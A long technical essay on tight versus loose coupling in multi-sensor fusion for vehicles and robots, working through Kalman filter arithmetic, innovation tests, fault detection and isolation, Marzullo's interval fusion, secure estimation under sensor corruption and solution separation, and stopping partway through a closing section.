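# Tight coupling in multi-sensor fusion and how one faulty sensor can bring down a system

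## What tight and loose coupling mean, and the argument against tight coupling

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Self-driving cars, drones, field robots and aircraft use it for state estimation, which finds the vehicle's own position, orientation and speed, and for object detection, which finds what surrounds the vehicle, such as other cars, pedestrians and walls. For either task, designers must choose how closely to join the sensors, and engineers call the result tightly or loosely coupled. Many engineers hold that tight coupling makes a system less safe, because the more closely its sensors are joined, the more easily one faulty sensor corrupts the whole.

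### Why machines combine sensors

*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how each common sensor's weaknesses follow from its physics. A camera measures light, which is enough to tell a cyclist from a signpost but leaves the distance to either one ambiguous. LiDAR measures distance precisely by timing the return of laser light, but rain and fog weaken the beam and cause false returns. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and closing speed and works well in poor visibility, but its angular resolution is coarse. A satellite positioning receiver (GNSS, which includes GPS) computes its position from its measured distances to several satellites. That position is typically good to 2–5 metres under open sky but much worse where buildings reflect the signals. An inertial sensor, or IMU, uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure the vehicle's motion 100 to 1,000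 times a second, but a position computed from these readings alone drifts further from the true position over time.

Different sensors often have different weaknesses. *GNSS-Stereo-Inertial SLAM for Arable Farming* (Cremona, Civera and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot in a crop field where the rows look alike to its cameras. Inertial sensors and wheel encoders track its motion well for a few metres and then drift. GNSS does not drift, but its readings scatter and the signal sometimes disappears. Combining the three can compensate for the weaknesses of each. Sensors that observe the same quantity also provide redundancy. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a system can check them against one another and keep working through noise spikes and dropouts. Engineers adopt tight coupling partly for robustness, but the argument against it is that it can make some designs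 less robust.

The standard tool for state estimation is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeats three steps. It predicts the current state from the previous one. It compares the prediction with a new measurement, and the difference between the two is the innovation. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the innovation. That fraction, the gain, depends on how accurate the filter assumes the prediction and the measurement to be. For a single quantity:

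corrected estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

gain = P / (P + R)

Here P is the assumed variance of the prediction's error, and R is the assumed variance of the measurement's error. Suppose a car's filter predicts that the car is 100 metres past a junction, and the GNSS receiver reports 104 metres. If P is 1 square metre and R is 3 square metres, the gain is 0.25 and the corrected estimate is 101 metres. *Introduction to Modern Navigation Systems* explains a combination of GPS and inertial navigation in which the filter multiplies the difference between the two systems' positions by the gain to correct the inertial estimate.

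Many recent robots optimise over a window of recent moments instead of filtering step by step, but they too weight each sensor's disagreement by its assumed accuracy. Engineers either fix that assumption in advance or write software that adjusts it as the vehicle moves. In both cases, the algorithm has no access to the sensor's true error.

### Tight and loose coupling

Tight coupling means fusing raw or lightly processed measurements in one shared estimator or neural representation. Loose coupling means each sensor channel first produces its own finished result, and the system then fuses those results.

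The oldest example is satellite navigation. A GPS receiver measures a pseudorange to each satellite, which is a distance that still includes the receiver's clock error. In a loosely coupled design, the receiver runs its own Kalman filter on the pseudoranges and outputs a position and velocity, which a second filter combines with the inertial data. In a tightly coupled design, a single filter combines the pseudoranges directly with the inertial data. The *NAVSTAR GPS User Equipment Introduction* (1996) makes the same distinction. It also gives reasons to prefer tight coupling: a single filter can account for satellite geometry and inertial errors together, whereas two filters in series can become unstable, and the second may poorly model the correlations among errors in the receiver's positions.

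In object detection, tightly and loosely coupled systems differ in what they merge. A tightly coupled detector uses a neural network to turn the camera images and the LiDAR points into two sets of features (arrays of numbers that encode edges, textures and shapes) and places both on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a top-down map of the surroundings. It joins the two sets cell by cell, and later layers of the network find objects in the joined grid. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) calls this "deeply coupled fusion". A loosely coupled detector runs one detector on the images and another on the LiDAR points, then merges their lists of objects. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) cites a system called CLOCs as a classic example, and says such designs are highly reliable because they still work with one modality (one type of sensor data), but often perform poorly.

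Researchers in object detection usually speak of early, mid-level and late fusion rather than "tight" and "loose" coupling. Early fusion, which merges raw data, and mid-level fusion, which merges features, correspond to tight coupling. Late fusion, which merges finished detections, corresponds to loose coupling.

### Three choices that the word runs together

"Coupling" covers three design decisions, and a designer can make each of them separately.

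Coupling can refer to how raw the fused data are. In *GNSS-INS Integration*, Soloviev, Farrell and Uijt de Haag order satellite-inertial designs on this scale. Loose integration fuses solutions, tight integration fuses measurements, and deep integration fuses at the level of signal processing.

Another is whether the sensors share one state or representation. Cremona and colleagues emphasise this criterion. They describe loosely coupled methods as leaving out the correlations between different sensors' measurements so that each estimate can run separately, and tightly coupled methods as placing all measurements in one optimisation problem. In their system, the shared state includes the robot's velocity and the biases (constant offsets) of its accelerometers and gyroscopes, as well as its position. A satellite measurement can therefore change the estimated bias of a gyroscope.

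The remaining decision is whether to feed the fused estimate back into the separate sensor channels. The *NAVSTAR* guide distinguishes open-loop designs, which have no such feedback, from closed-loop designs, in which the filter continually recalibrates the inertial system. A freshly calibrated inertial system stays accurate for longer after the GPS signal disappears, but the same feedback can carry a GPS error into the inertial system.

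Setting the guide's four navigation designs beside the two kinds of detector makes the differences easier to see.

| Design | What enters the fusion step | Feedback | Separate results that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose navigation, open loop | GPS position and velocity | None | GPS position; uncorrected inertial position |
| Loose navigation, closed loop | GPS position and velocity | To the inertial system | GPS position |
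| Tight navigation, open loop | Satellite ranges and their rates of change | None | Uncorrected inertial position |
| Tight navigation, closed loop | Satellite ranges and their rates of change | To the inertial system | None |
| Detector with merged features | Camera and LiDAR features | Usually none | None |
| Detector with merged lists | Detected objects | Usually none | Camera list; LiDAR list |

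The distinctions in the second and third rows apply to both tightly and loosely coupled designs. In a loosely coupled design with feedback, a bad GPS position can miscalibrate a healthy inertial system, whereas a tightly coupled design without feedback keeps an inertial position that drifts but is unaffected by GPS errors. A federated filter, in which a master filter combines the estimates of separate filters, one per sensor, can also be built with or without feedback. An experiment that compares "tight" with "loose" may therefore be measuring the effect of feedback, or of how raw the data are, and its result applies only to designs that make the same choices.

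Some systems fit neither label. Han, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built *DAMS-LIO*, a LiDAR-inertial system that follows what they call the loosely coupled model. When the surroundings offer the LiDAR too little geometry, as in a long tunnel, the system also takes in a finished motion estimate from another source and processes it in the same filter update as the individual LiDAR points.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used "tight coupling" for processes with so little slack between their parts that trouble in one directly affects the next. He recommended looser coupling in some dangerous systems to stop failures from spreading. Perrow was describing the slack in a whole operation, such as a nuclear power station, whereas in sensor fusion the term describes which data enter which estimator. The shared term is therefore not enough reason to apply his conclusions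 to sensor fusion.

### Faults, errors and failures

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, according to FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true or specified one, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*. A failure occurs when a component or system stops behaving as intended because of a fault, according to FAME's *Failure* (2025). For example, a damaged antenna cable is a fault, a position that is 15 metres off is an error, and a car losing the ability to keep to its lane is a failure.

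Unforeseen operating conditions can also cause errors in a sensor that has no fault. A working GNSS receiver, for example, gives wrong distances when a glass tower reflects the signals. A broken part and a reflection cause much the same problem for the estimator, so research on sensor faults commonly covers both. The hardest cases are silent faults, in which a sensor gives wrong but plausible data without any warning. A dead camera is comparatively easy to handle because the missing images reveal the failure.

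ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, one element fails from some root cause, and its failure then makes another element fail. In a common-cause failure, two or more elements fail directly from a single event or root cause, not from each other's failure. The standard also describes a special case that matters for any scheme that compares sensors. If a system treats a difference of 5 °C or more between two temperature sensors as a fault, it won't detect both sensors going wrong in the same way, because the difference stays under 5 °C.

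The argument against tight coupling is about cascades, in which one sensor's fault spreads through the system. It does not apply when fog degrades a camera and a LiDAR together, because the fog is a common cause and processing the two sensors separately would not prevent the degradation.

Fault detection means noticing that some sensor is wrong, and fault isolation means identifying which one so that the system can exclude it. If two position sources disagree by 20 metres, the system can detect a fault but can't tell which source is wrong. A third source makes a majority vote possible, provided that no more than one of the three is wrong. After a fault, designers hope for graceful degradation, in which the system loses performance in proportion to the sensing it has lost and still operates safely. For example, a car that loses its LiDAR degrades gracefully if it slows down instead of continuing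 at full speed while missing half the pedestrians.

### The argument in five premises

Han and colleagues give a short version of the argument for robot navigation. Tightly coupled methods, they write, may be susceptible to sensor failures because most of them use a single estimation engine, and they describe loosely coupled approaches as more resilient. For object detection, *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) argues that training a network jointly on several modalities makes them dependent on one another, so that the failure of one sensor leads to "cascading performance degradation". Both versions leave steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

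1. A shared estimate takes in the error of every sensor that contributes to it.
2. Some errors pass the system's checks.
3. The corrupted estimate makes healthy sensors look wrong.
4. No uncorrupted estimate is left to fall back on.
5. Planning and control act on the corrupted result.

The conclusion is that one faulty sensor can bring down the whole system. This follows only if all five premises hold for the same fault in the same design, so a designer can block this route to failure by making any one of them false.

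Premise 1 follows almost directly from arithmetic. With the gain of 0.25 from the earlier example, an 8-metre error in a GNSS measurement moves the estimate by 2 metres, and if the error persists, each further measurement pulls the estimate in the same direction. The size of the pull depends on how accurate the system assumes the sensor to be. *Ultra-Fusion* (2026) warns that if the system keeps fusing a degraded sensor with fixed confidence, the optimisation may become biased or the system may lose track of its position. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) explains that in neural detectors, corrupted or zero-filled LiDAR features make the joined grid unlike the data on which the network trained, and the unreliable features pass into later layers. These problems are not unique to tight coupling, since a loosely coupled system that averages a bad position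 with a good one also takes in part of the error at its final step.

Checks are meant to catch such errors before the measurements are fused. The usual check in a Kalman filter is the innovation test, which rejects a measurement that lies too far from the prediction. Premise 2 is that such checks are not enough, and silent faults are the reason to believe it. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* points out that reflected GNSS signals can pass the ordinary checks on signal strength and satellite geometry, and that filters cannot detect constant biases if they assume errors average out to zero.

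The third premise matters most, because it explains how one bad sensor can make several look bad. Suppose the car is 100 metres past the junction. On an open stretch of road, where the LiDAR had nothing to match against its map, a persistent GNSS error has shifted the estimate to 108 metres. The LiDAR now recognises a building and correctly puts the car at 100 metres. The filter predicted 108, so the innovation is 8 metres. If the filter rejects anything beyond 5 metres, it discards the healthy LiDAR reading and keeps the faulty GNSS reading, which agrees with the prediction because the same error shifted the prediction. A shared state can also do this damage less visibly. The filter can account for part of the GNSS error by changing its estimate of a healthy gyroscope's bias, and the wrong estimate can outlast the fault.

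A neural detector that merges features normally contains no such test. The camera's features reach the joined grid intact, but later layers learned to use them alongside good LiDAR features and may use them incorrectly when the LiDAR features are bad. If they do, useful data is wasted, as in the Kalman case, but the mechanism is different, so a finding about one case does not establish the same for the other.

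Premise 4 depends on what the designers chose to keep rather than on mathematics, so whether it holds depends on the vehicle. In the tightly coupled navigation designs of the *NAVSTAR* guide, the filter computes only one navigation solution. The theory allows a second, independent estimator to run beside it, but this requires more computing and more testing.

In the *Survey*'s example for premise 5, a camera and a LiDAR slip out of alignment by one degree, which shifts the apparent position of an object 100 metres away by 1.75 metres. The software then matches a pedestrian in the image with the wrong LiDAR points. Because the tracker receives consistent data, it reports the position with high confidence, and the prediction module forecasts too narrow a range of movements. The planner then accepts a gap in traffic where the true probability of a collision exceeds its limit. The overconfidence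 does as much harm as the position error, because the planner could have waited if the position had been marked as uncertain.

### What loose coupling should change, and how to test it

Proponents of loose coupling expect it to make premises 3 and 4 false. Each channel compares new measurements only with its own earlier estimates, so a GNSS error cannot make the LiDAR measurements look wrong to the LiDAR's own filter. Each channel also produces a finished result, so a usable position or list of objects remains after another channel becomes faulty. In the junction example, the merging step would receive 108 metres from one channel and 100 metres from the other.

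That benefit depends on three conditions. The merged estimate must not feed back into the channels, or its error will return to them. The channels must not share a sensor, because two filters that rely on the same inertial unit will both be affected by its faults. The merging step must also be able to isolate the faulty channel, and a disagreement between 108 and 100 does not show which is right. Han and colleagues add that the loosely coupled robots they review use one main estimator, usually LiDAR-based, and use the other sources only to supply its starting guess, so the final result still depends on the quality of the LiDAR data.

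The main counterargument concerns premise 2. A tightly coupled filter receives each satellite's range separately, so one bad range may stand out against seven good ones, whereas a loosely coupled filter receives only the finished position, into which the receiver may already have mixed the bad range. Tight coupling could therefore let fewer faults in, even if those that do get in spread further. Han and colleagues grant that tightly coupled methods improve accuracy and robustness in most scenarios and place the weakness in extreme conditions. The *Survey* says driving systems are reliable only when engineers build them as one coherent measurement system "rather than as loosely coupled modules", yet it also reports that late fusion remains the preferred fallback where nobody can guarantee the calibration. The dispute depends largely on whether better checking at premise 2 outweighs weaker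 containment at premises 3 and 4, and the answer may differ by type of fault.

Different kinds of evidence test different premises. Using estimation theory, researchers can calculate how much of a given error enters an estimate and how large an error can pass a given test. These calculations cover premises 1 and 2 and show when premise 3 should follow. Simulations suit premises 3 and 4, because the experimenter knows the true position, can inject the same fault into shared and separate filters, and can see whether the healthy sensors correct the estimate. Field trials expose systems to real dust, darkness and signal loss, but they usually compare whole systems, so they rarely show which premise failed. Benchmarks that corrupt or remove one input of a neural detector test the versions of premises 1 and 3 that apply to neural networks. Attack experiments test premise 2 most severely, because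 the attacker searches for errors that pass the checks.

Tests that examine only the estimate cannot assess premise 5. That requires injecting faults into a complete driving system, with a planner and controller running, or investigating a real accident. An investigation can trace a fault through to the harm, but it covers a single event, and accidents are a biased sample because faults that a system contained seldom lead to an inquiry. Deployed designs are mainly relevant to premise 4, since their architecture shows whether the engineers kept an independent estimate as a backup.

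## What estimation theory says about the spread and detection of a fault

Anyone can check with pencil and paper whether the first three premises of the argument follow from the estimator's equations.

### How one error reaches the whole state

Real filters estimate several quantities at once. The filter holds a list of them, the state, and a covariance matrix, which is a table of the assumed error variance of each quantity and of how the errors in different quantities vary together. When a measurement arrives, the filter computes:

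corrected state = predicted state + K × innovation

corrected covariance = (I − K × C) × predicted covariance

K is the gain, which now has one entry for each quantity in the state. C specifies which quantities the sensor measures, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If the reading has a bias b, the innovation changes by b and the whole state estimate shifts by K × b.

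In the earlier Kalman filter example, the car's predicted position had a variance of 1, the GNSS receiver had a variance of 3, and the gain was 0.25. If the filter also tracks speed, with a predicted variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 between speed and position, the gain for speed is 0.5 / (1 + 3) = 0.125. An 8-metre GNSS error then shifts the position estimate by 2 metres and the speed estimate by 1 metre per second, even though the receiver never measured speed. The error affects the speed estimate through the covariance, which reflects the reasonable assumption that a car further along than predicted has probably been going faster. The same covariance allows a good GNSS reading to correct a bad speed estimate.

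The formula for the corrected covariance does not include the measurement, and neither does the longer, numerically more stable version in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. In the example, the variance of the position falls from 1 to 0.75 and that of the speed from 1 to about 0.94, whether the receiver is right or 8 metres out. In the second case, the stated uncertainty shrinks while the true error grows, which is one source of the overconfidence in premise 5. The uncertainty responds to bad data only if the designer adds a mechanism that rejects the reading or raises R, the variance assumed for the sensor.

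The same arithmetic applies when a loosely coupled system merges its channels, but without feedback the other channels keep their own speeds and sensor calibrations.

### The innovation test and its blind spots

The standard check compares the innovation with the size it should have if nothing is wrong. For a single measurement:

test statistic = innovation² / (P + R)

P is again the variance of the prediction's error. If the filter's assumptions are correct and no sensor is faulty, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A filter with a 95% test therefore rejects any measurement whose statistic is above 3.84. With several measurements, the filter combines all the innovations into one statistic and uses a higher threshold.

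For the car above, P + R is 4. A sudden 8-metre error gives 64 / 4 = 16, and the filter rejects the reading. An error of 3.9 metres gives 3.8, passes, and moves the position by just under 1 metre. More generally, no single accepted reading can move an estimate by more than 1.96 times the standard deviation the filter predicted for that estimate. If the prediction was good, the filter therefore either catches a sudden error or accepts one that is fairly harmless.

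The test weakens as P grows, because an uncertain prediction makes a large innovation look normal. Chidambaram, Hylbert and Silva (2025) saw this effect in *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques*, when they compared two Kalman filters for nonlinear motion on a simulated satellite with a star tracker, a magnetometer and gyroscopes. The extended filter approximates the equations of motion with straight lines, whereas the unscented filter passes a set of sample points through the full equations. The extended filter's test removed a spike lasting 0.3 seconds. The unscented filter missed small spikes, and Chidambaram and colleagues attribute this to the spread of its sample points, which inflated the variance in the denominator.

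Testing many measurements together also reduces sensitivity. The satellite's sensors deliver 11 numbers at each step. A single statistic for all 11 detected a gyroscope spike only when it reached 1 radian per second, but a separate statistic for the gyroscopes' three numbers detected a spike of 0.75. The thresholds account for much of the difference. In the pooled test, ordinary noise contributes 11 on average towards a threshold of 19.7, so the spike must supply the remaining 8.7. In the separate test, noise contributes 3 on average towards a threshold of 7.8, which leaves 4.8 for the spike to supply.

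Averaging the measurements before testing them is worse still. In the earlier case of one bad satellite range among eight, suppose the ranges are equally good measurements of one quantity, each with variance 1, and the bad one has a bias of 5. In a filter that receives all eight, the bad range lies 4.7 standard deviations from its expected value. If the receiver instead outputs only the average of the eight ranges, the error shrinks to 0.625. A second filter that compares this average with a prediction of variance 1 computes a discrepancy of only 0.6 standard deviations and accepts it. Real satellite ranges come from different directions and do not average so simply, but the same principle applies. A loosely coupled design can recover much of the lost ability to detect faults if the receiver tests its own ranges before it outputs a position.

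### Why two sensors can detect a fault and three can isolate it

A static example shows what a third sensor adds. Three sensors measure the same fixed quantity, whose true value is 0. Sensor A has an error variance of 1 and a bias of 5, while sensors B and C each have an error variance of 4 and no bias. Without random noise, A reads 5 and the other two read 0.

With A and B only, the best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

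estimate = (5/1 + 0/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 4.0

The estimate lies close to the faulty sensor because that sensor is supposed to be the more precise one. The two readings differ by 5, and their difference should have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the test statistic is 25 / 5 = 5.0. This is above the threshold of 3.84, so the system detects a fault.

Nothing in the data shows which sensor is wrong. If the true value were 5 and B had a bias of −5, the readings would be exactly the same, and so would anything an algorithm computed from them. A poorly designed algorithm might still flag one sensor as faulty. The residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the combined estimate, are 1 for A and 4 for B. Dividing each residual by its sensor's noise gives 1 for A and 2 for B, so an algorithm that flags the larger value would pick B, the healthy sensor.

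This comparison is biased against B because a sensor with a large weight, like A, pulls the estimate towards its own reading and so shrinks its own residual. The correct variance for a residual is the sensor's variance minus the combined estimate's variance (0.8 here). With that correction, the two residuals are exactly equal at 2.24 standard deviations.

Adding sensor C lowers the estimate to 3.33 and breaks the tie, but only if the algorithm uses the correct variance, as the two right-hand columns show.

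| Sensor | Reading | Size of residual | Divided by the sensor's own noise | Divided by the correct residual deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faulty) | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.89 |
| B | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| C | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.83 |

The system can now identify A as faulty, remove it and compute a new estimate of 0 from B and C. This assumes that only one sensor is faulty, because the readings would be the same if the true value were 5 and B and C shared a bias of −5. Random noise will also sometimes reverse the order, since the gap between 2.89 and 1.83 is not large.

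A larger bias illustrates premise 3. All three normalised residuals grow in proportion to the bias, and once it exceeds about 5.4, those of B and C also pass 1.96, so two healthy sensors fail a 95% test because of an error in the third. A system that discards every failing sensor loses all three, while one that starts from the same corrupt estimate but removes only the worst sensor and recomputes still recovers the right answer.

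### A slow drift that the test does not catch

The innovation test compares each measurement with a prediction based partly on earlier measurements. If a sensor's error grows slowly enough, the prediction drifts with it, and the test can miss the fault.

For example, suppose a filter with a gain of 0.2 tracks a quantity whose true value stays at 0, and its only sensor has a variance of 1. The sensor begins to drift by 0.05 per step. At first the estimate lags behind, so the innovation grows, and the larger innovation makes the estimate move faster. The innovation stops growing when the estimate also moves by 0.05 per step, which requires an innovation of 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

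A gain of 0.2 with R = 1 implies P = 0.25, so the innovation should have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12. The drift thus produces a steady innovation of about 0.22 standard deviations, far below the 1.96 that would trigger the test. After 200 steps the sensor reads 10 and the estimate is wrong by about 9.8. The filter still reports a standard deviation of 0.45, so the true error is about 22 times the reported standard deviation. Random noise would trigger the test in 5% of steps even without a fault, and the drift raises that rate only to about 5.6%.

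Engineers try to detect such faults by examining a run of innovations. Chidambaram and colleagues averaged the test statistic over a moving window and detected a gyroscope fault that lasted 10 seconds. That method would do little to detect the drift above, which would raise the average statistic only from 1 to about 1.05. The threshold is 3.84, because they judge the average by the same chi-square distribution as a single reading. Averaging the innovations themselves works better, because noise of opposite signs cancels while the drift does not. But this test still needs about 85 steps to have an even chance of detecting the drift, and by then the estimate is off by 4. Longer windows detect slower drifts, but they also accumulate small errors in the filter's motion model, which then look like faults.

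Chidambaram and colleagues had more success with a different remedy for a constant gyroscope bias. They added the bias to the state, so the filter estimated and subtracted it. This works because the star tracker and magnetometer provide orientation independently of the gyroscope, which reveals the bias. This benefit of a shared state disappears if the star tracker drifts instead.

### Limits that apply to every architecture

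Better tests cannot remove the ambiguity about which of two sensors is faulty. Two lines of research, one starting from loose coupling and the other from tight coupling, derive how many faulty sensors any system can tolerate.

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, combines finished sensor readings, as a loosely coupled system does. Each sensor reports an interval, and a healthy sensor's interval always contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. Marzullo's algorithm returns the interval from the lowest to the highest value that satisfies this condition.

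In the junction example, suppose the LiDAR places the car between 99 and 101 metres and the GNSS receiver places it between 106 and 110. The intervals do not overlap, so at least one is wrong. If either could be faulty, the only safe answer is the whole range from 99 to 110 metres. Suppose wheel encoders, starting from a known point, then give 98 to 102 metres. Two of the three intervals now overlap, from 99 to 101 metres. The GNSS interval lies entirely outside that range, so the system can identify the receiver as faulty.

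A third sensor does not always reveal which sensor is faulty. Suppose three sensors report 98–101, 100–106 and 105.9–109 metres. The first and third cannot both be right, but each overlaps the second. The algorithm returns 100–106 metres and cannot identify the faulty sensor. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a four-sensor example of the same problem. Rushby used a computer proof system to verify that the fused interval always contains the true value, as long as no more than f sensors are faulty.

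Rushby also describes how a small change in one sensor's interval can cause a large change in the fused interval, which matters for premise 5. If the third interval above started 20 centimetres higher, at 106.1 metres instead of 105.9, it would no longer touch the second, and the fused interval would shrink from a width of 6 metres to 1 metre (100–101 metres). Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the control system to the actuators. A later algorithm by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids these jumps but sometimes produces a somewhat wider interval.

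Marzullo's bounds depend on how sensors fail. When fewer than half are faulty, the fused interval is no wider than that of at least one sensor in the set, but that sensor may be faulty and report a very wide interval. To guarantee a fused interval no wider than some working sensor's, fewer than a third may be faulty, so tolerating one such fault takes four sensors. Less redundancy is needed if every faulty sensor signals its failure, because the system can then lose all but one and still have a correct reading.

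The second line of research, like a tightly coupled filter, starts from raw measurements and a shared model of the system's motion. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) asked when an algorithm can recover the exact state even though an attacker controls q of the sensors and can make them report anything. Assuming that the healthy sensors are free of noise and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, they proved that recovery is possible if and only if every change in the state would alter the readings of more than 2q sensors over the period observed.

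*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses the condition in terms of observability. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state, and s-sparse observable if it remains observable after any s sensors are removed. The state can be recovered with s corrupted sensors only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

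The factor of two arises because two different states can both fit the data, one if a certain s sensors are corrupt and the other if a different s are. Together, the two sets contain at most 2s sensors, and the readings from all the remaining sensors fit both states equally well. Such a tie is impossible only if those remaining sensors can determine the state by themselves. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee the correct state once half or more of the sensors are corrupt.

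Detection has a more generous limit. *Linear system security* (2017) defines a security index, the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must corrupt to avoid detection altogether. Half that number is enough to prevent correction. A system with seven sensors and an index of 5 therefore needs five corrupted sensors for an undetectable attack but only three for an uncorrectable one. For noise-free sensors that all measure the same quantity, the index equals the number of sensors, which gives these limits:

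| Sensors | Most corrupted sensors with detection guaranteed | Most corrupted sensors with correction guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The first row is the tie between A and B in general form.

Vehicles often do worse than such a table suggests, because their sensors measure different things. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems reach the best possible limit, but "almost all" refers to systems with arbitrary numbers in their matrices. Consider a car with three sensors: GNSS, a LiDAR matched to a map, and wheel encoders. If the car's whole path were shifted by 8 metres, the GNSS and LiDAR readings would change, but the encoder readings would stay the same because they record only movement. Only two sensors respond to the shift, and tolerating one corrupted sensor requires more than two that do. If GNSS and LiDAR have disagreed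 by 8 metres ever since the car started, the encoders cannot show which is wrong. They could help if one of the two positions suddenly jumped by 8 metres, because they would have recorded a real movement of that size.

These results also leave out the practical difficulties of computation and noise. The best possible algorithm looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data. Fawzi and colleagues note that this search is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They propose a faster algorithm that tolerates fewer corrupted sensors in some systems. Noise can also hide small errors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states the sparse-observability condition for exact recovery without noise and uses the same idea to build a detector for noisy systems.

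Spreading the computation over several processors does not remove the limits either. Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems*, argue that centralised methods are vulnerable to single points of failure and that local processing makes a system more resilient. Their argument is sound for a processor that stops working, but weaker for a sensor that gives plausible wrong data, because spreading the computation adds no healthy sensors to contradict it. In some of the algorithms they survey, the processors also exchange results until they agree on one estimate, and this exchange can carry an error from one processor to the next, as feedback does. The survey therefore also covers methods for finding and isolating the faulty node.

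### Isolating a fault inside a tightly coupled design

A tightly coupled system can maintain estimates that a given fault does not affect. In solution separation, the system computes a full estimate from all the sensors and, in parallel, several partial estimates that each omit one sensor. If sensor A is faulty, every estimate is corrupt except the one that omits A. The system compares each partial estimate with the full one and checks for an unusually large difference.

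In the static example with three sensors, the full estimate is 3.33. Leaving out A gives 0, and leaving out B or C gives 4.0. The gaps from the full estimate are therefore 3.33 for A and 0.67 for B and C. The variance of each gap is the variance of the partial estimate minus that of the full one, so the gaps should have standard deviations of 1.15 for A and 0.37 for B and C. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation gives 2.89 for A and 1.83 for B and C, the same figures as the corrected residuals.

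*An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) shows that for a single fault in satellite positioning, solution separation is equivalent to a simpler test that compares each measurement with the value predicted from all the others. Earlier work had shown that solution separation is optimal in that case, so the simpler test is optimal too. The paper reports that solution separation takes four times as much computation as the simpler test when the receiver uses one satellite constellation. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), which extends the comparison to several simultaneous faults, reports that it takes three times as much.

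Parallel estimates are especially useful for detecting slow drift. If the filter in the drift example is given a second, healthy sensor of the same quality, and another filter uses only that sensor, the full estimate follows the drift at about half speed while the partial estimate stays near 0. The difference between the two estimates reaches 1.96 times its standard deviation after about 23 steps, when the full estimate is wrong by only 0.5. A test based on single innovations would let the error grow much larger, because the prediction it checks against moves with the fault. Identifying which sensor is drifting again requires a third sensor, because with only two, the filter that omits the healthy one departs from the full estimate just as fast in the opposite direction.

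Extending the method from satellite ranges to a filter with several kinds of sensor requires care, because a Kalman filter's prediction carries past errors forward. *Integrity Monitoring for All-Source Navigation Enhanced by Kalman Filter based Solution Separation* rewrites the filter's update to treat the prediction as one more measurement, and includes an error in the prediction among the possible faults. The ordinary innovation test uses the prediction as its reference and can only reject the new reading, so it may discard a healthy sensor when the prediction is wrong.

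The main drawback of solution separation is the number of estimates it needs. To guard against one fault among ten sensors, the system needs ten partial estimates besides the full one, and guarding against two at once adds 45 more. Knowles and Gao (2024), in *Greedy Detection and Exclusion of Multiple Faults using Euclidean Distance Matrices*, counted 48 navigation satellites in view over Denver and calculated that removing eight faulty ones would require considering about 370 million combinations. They consider solution separation an excellent choice for aircraft, which have an open view of the sky, few faults at a time and well-understood errors, but unworkable when many signals are bad, as happens among tall buildings.

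Faster methods avoid the full search. The usual one removes the measurement with the largest normalised residual, recomputes the position and repeats until the remaining measurements agree. Knowles and Gao replaced the repeated position calculation with a test on the table of squared distances between the receiver and the satellites, which has a recognisable mathematical structure when all the distances are consistent. In simulations with 2,601 satellite arrangements and in recordings from seven Android phones, their method ran about ten times faster than the usual one and excluded faults with similar accuracy. Both methods remove measurements one at a time and never restore one, so they can remove a good measurement when several faulty satellites happen to agree with one another.

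Parallel estimates also need enough good sensors. If the only alternative to GNSS is an inertial sensor, the estimate that omits GNSS drifts and becomes more uncertain, so GNSS errors must be increasingly large to be detected. A partial filter must also exclude the sensor it omits from the start, because a filter initialized from the full estimate after the alarm may include the error.

A single backup filter can be enough when a designer is concerned about one particular sensor. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust State Estimation and Integrity Monitoring within Multi-Sensor Navigation System*, built a tightly coupled GNSS-inertial system for a small electric vehicle. It checks the inertial sensor's acceleration and turning rate against limits calculated from the vehicle's control inputs and a simple model of its motion. If the readings fall outside those limits, the system switches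 to a fallback filter that uses the satellite measurements without the inertial sensor. This filter estimates position and speed but not orientation, because accurate orientation depends on the gyroscopes. Liu and colleagues assume that a separate check has already removed faulty satellite measurements, so the fallback protects only against inertial sensor faults.

### Which premises the mathematics supports

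Premise 1 holds for any linear estimator that gives the faulty sensor some weight, including the merging step of a loosely coupled system. Tight coupling also spreads the error to quantities that the sensor does not measure. A check that detects the fault can set the sensor's weight to zero, so the premise applies to an error only once the system has accepted it.

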